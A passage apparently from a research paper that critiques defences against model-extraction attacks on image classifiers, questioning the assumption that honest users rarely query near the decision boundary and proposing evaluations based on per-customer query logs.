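Its objective is weak against an attacker with realistic, unaltered photographs, which is the case that motivates it. The first term keeps the new model close to the original on these photographs, so most of the answers should still be good training labels. The second term acts mainly on altered pictures, but an honest user's photograph can look very similar to these if it is badly cropped or has odd colours, and the first term doesn't protect the accuracy of that answer. A convincing evaluation would therefore report the defended model's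 accuracy on such photographs separately, and test the defence against substitutes trained on unaltered data from the victim's domain.

### How often honest users come near the boundary

Defences that treat queries the classifier is uncertain about as suspicious depend on an assumption like the one in *CITED*, that attackers query near the decision boundary and ordinary users seldom do.

The claim about attackers holds only for some of them. InverseNet and Black-Box Ripper search for inputs that the victim classifies with confidence, and an attacker who sends random photographs of the right kind doesn't select for confidence.

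The evidence on what honest users' queries look like comes from benchmarks. Kariyappa and Qureshi compared the highest probability that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave for each query in three sets. Held-out test pictures mostly got high values, while queries from Knockoff Nets and Jacobian augmentation tended to get lower ones. But the test pictures come from the same collection as the training data, not from users who needed them classified.

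Ordinary inputs fall near the boundary more often when the classes overlap more. In the earlier example with two bell curves, an honest client with 500 queries would send about 14 from within 0.25 of the boundary when the spread is 1, and usually none when it is 0.5. An attacker who sends half of 500 queries there would send 250, so a defender could tolerate some overlap if all customers sent the same mix of inputs.

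A large share of a legitimate customer's queries could lie near the decision boundary if the customer has already removed the easy cases. A clinic might use a classifier only for scans on which its doctors disagree, and a moderation team might forward only the posts that its own filter couldn't decide. Such customers also depend most on unaltered answers to those queries.

Testing the assumption would require query logs from a working service, sorted by customer. Researchers could measure the share of each customer's queries on which the victim's two highest probabilities are close, then run known attacks with the same number of queries and compare their shares. They should set the alarm threshold on one group of customers and count false alarms on another, including customers who joined later or use the service for unusual purposes. If the most unusual honest customers have shares as high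 as the attackers', no threshold on this measure can separate the two groups, even if the average customer almost never sends queries near the boundary.
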